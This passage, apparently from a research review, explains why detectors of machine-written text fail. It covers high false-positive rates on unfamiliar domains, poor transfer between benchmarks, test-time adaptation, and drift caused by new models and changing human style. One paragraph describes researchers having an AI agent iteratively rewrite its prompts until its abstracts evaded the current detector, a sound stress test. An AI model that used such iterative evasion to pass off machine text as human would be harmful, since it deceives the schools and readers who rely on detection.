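The detectors also gave 99.4% of the texts a probability of machine authorship of either at most 5% or at least 95%, but only 69% of these confident judgements were correct. About 3,080 were wrong, and nearly all of these were false positives. If a school's detector failed in this way, it would flag more than 500 of the 900 honest students in the earlier example.

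The problem doesn't show up in AUROC, a common summary measure. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one, and it averaged 0.934 on the unseen domains. A detector can achieve this while giving most human-written texts a score of 0.96, as long as it gives machine-written ones 0.99. It ranks the texts well, but any ordinary threshold would label most of the human-written ones as machine-written. Correcting the threshold requires texts from the new domain that are known to be human-written.

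Even with the threshold adjusted to flag 1% of human-written texts, the detectors caught only 59% of machine-written ones on average, compared with 80% on familiar domains. Detection rates ranged from 27% on one set of news articles to 87% on a set of online debates.

Shen and colleagues also trained a detector on each of four benchmarks and tested it on the others. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

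| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (mixed) | FAID (academic texts) | MIRAGE (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

Transfer between benchmarks isn't always this poor. The detector trained on MAGE caught 90% of the machine-written texts in HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers. But a good score on one benchmark is evidently a poor guide to the score on another. Training on several benchmarks together narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

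A few labelled examples from the new domain also helped. Shen's team adapted the detector using ten human-written and ten machine-written texts from the unseen MAGE domain. They then averaged the outputs of the adapted and original detectors, giving the original more weight when it was more confident. The combination caught 69% of machine-written texts at the 1% rate, recovering about half of the loss.

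### New models, altered texts and changing human style

Labelled examples are often unavailable once a detector is in use. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested whether a detector could adapt without them. They mainly used scientific abstracts from 2010 to 2025 and paired each one with a version rewritten by a language model.

The method, called test-time adaptation, uses a collection of known human texts and a batch of incoming texts of unknown authorship. It searches for a classifier that labels all the known human texts as human, but as few of the incoming texts as possible. If the incoming human texts resemble the known ones, the classifier still labels them as human and labels the rest as machine-written. This works best when many machine-written texts in the batch resemble one another.

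No method can succeed if people and machines write alike. Ren and colleagues state the limit as

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on human-written and machine-written texts. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of text is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.2, no detector could exceed 60% balanced accuracy.

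For altered texts, the researchers ran three rounds of testing, much as in ANLI but with an AI agent instead of human writers. In each round, the agent revised the instructions for rewriting abstracts until the results passed the current detector. The researchers then retrained an ordinary detector on all the machine-written texts from earlier rounds. By the third round the agent needed more attempts, but it still succeeded. The ordinary detector caught 49% of the machine-written sentences, compared with 99% for the adapting detector.

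The published balanced accuracies imply that both detectors also flagged about 10% of human-written sentences. At that rate, half the flags in the school example are wrong. By contrast, Pangram's commercial detector had almost no false positives in either test, but it caught only 27% of altered abstracts, compared with 96% of plainly machine-written ones. Since it judged whole abstracts and the others judged single sentences, the figures don't show which detector is better.

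New models caused similar failures. A detector trained on texts from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those from gpt-oss-120b, whereas detectors tested on texts from the same model they were trained on nearly always caught more than 89%. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts it wrote as wholly or partly machine-written. Pangram did much better after an update in May. The company had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues can't explain the discrepancy but suggest that text length or their instructions to the model may have caused it.

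Human writing changes too, but this is harder to study because nobody can be sure which texts published since 2022 were written by people. The researchers therefore imagined that language models had become common after 2010. They trained an ordinary detector with human-written abstracts from 2010 and tested it on abstracts up to 2020, all also written by humans. Its false positive rate on sentences rose from 14% to 27%. The adapting detector received known machine-written texts in this test instead of known human ones, and its rate stayed near 10%.

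A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written had the same weakness. When Ren's team trained it on 2010 data, it estimated that language models had written 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020, although the true share in both years was almost zero. Studies that use such estimates to track the spread of machine-written text may therefore be measuring ordinary changes in human style as well.

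Using old texts is the cheapest way to be sure that a human wrote them, but they become less like current writing every year. The only solution Ren and colleagues know of is to pay people to write new texts and make sure they don't use a language model. However, Ren and colleagues point out that paid writing differs from other human writing.
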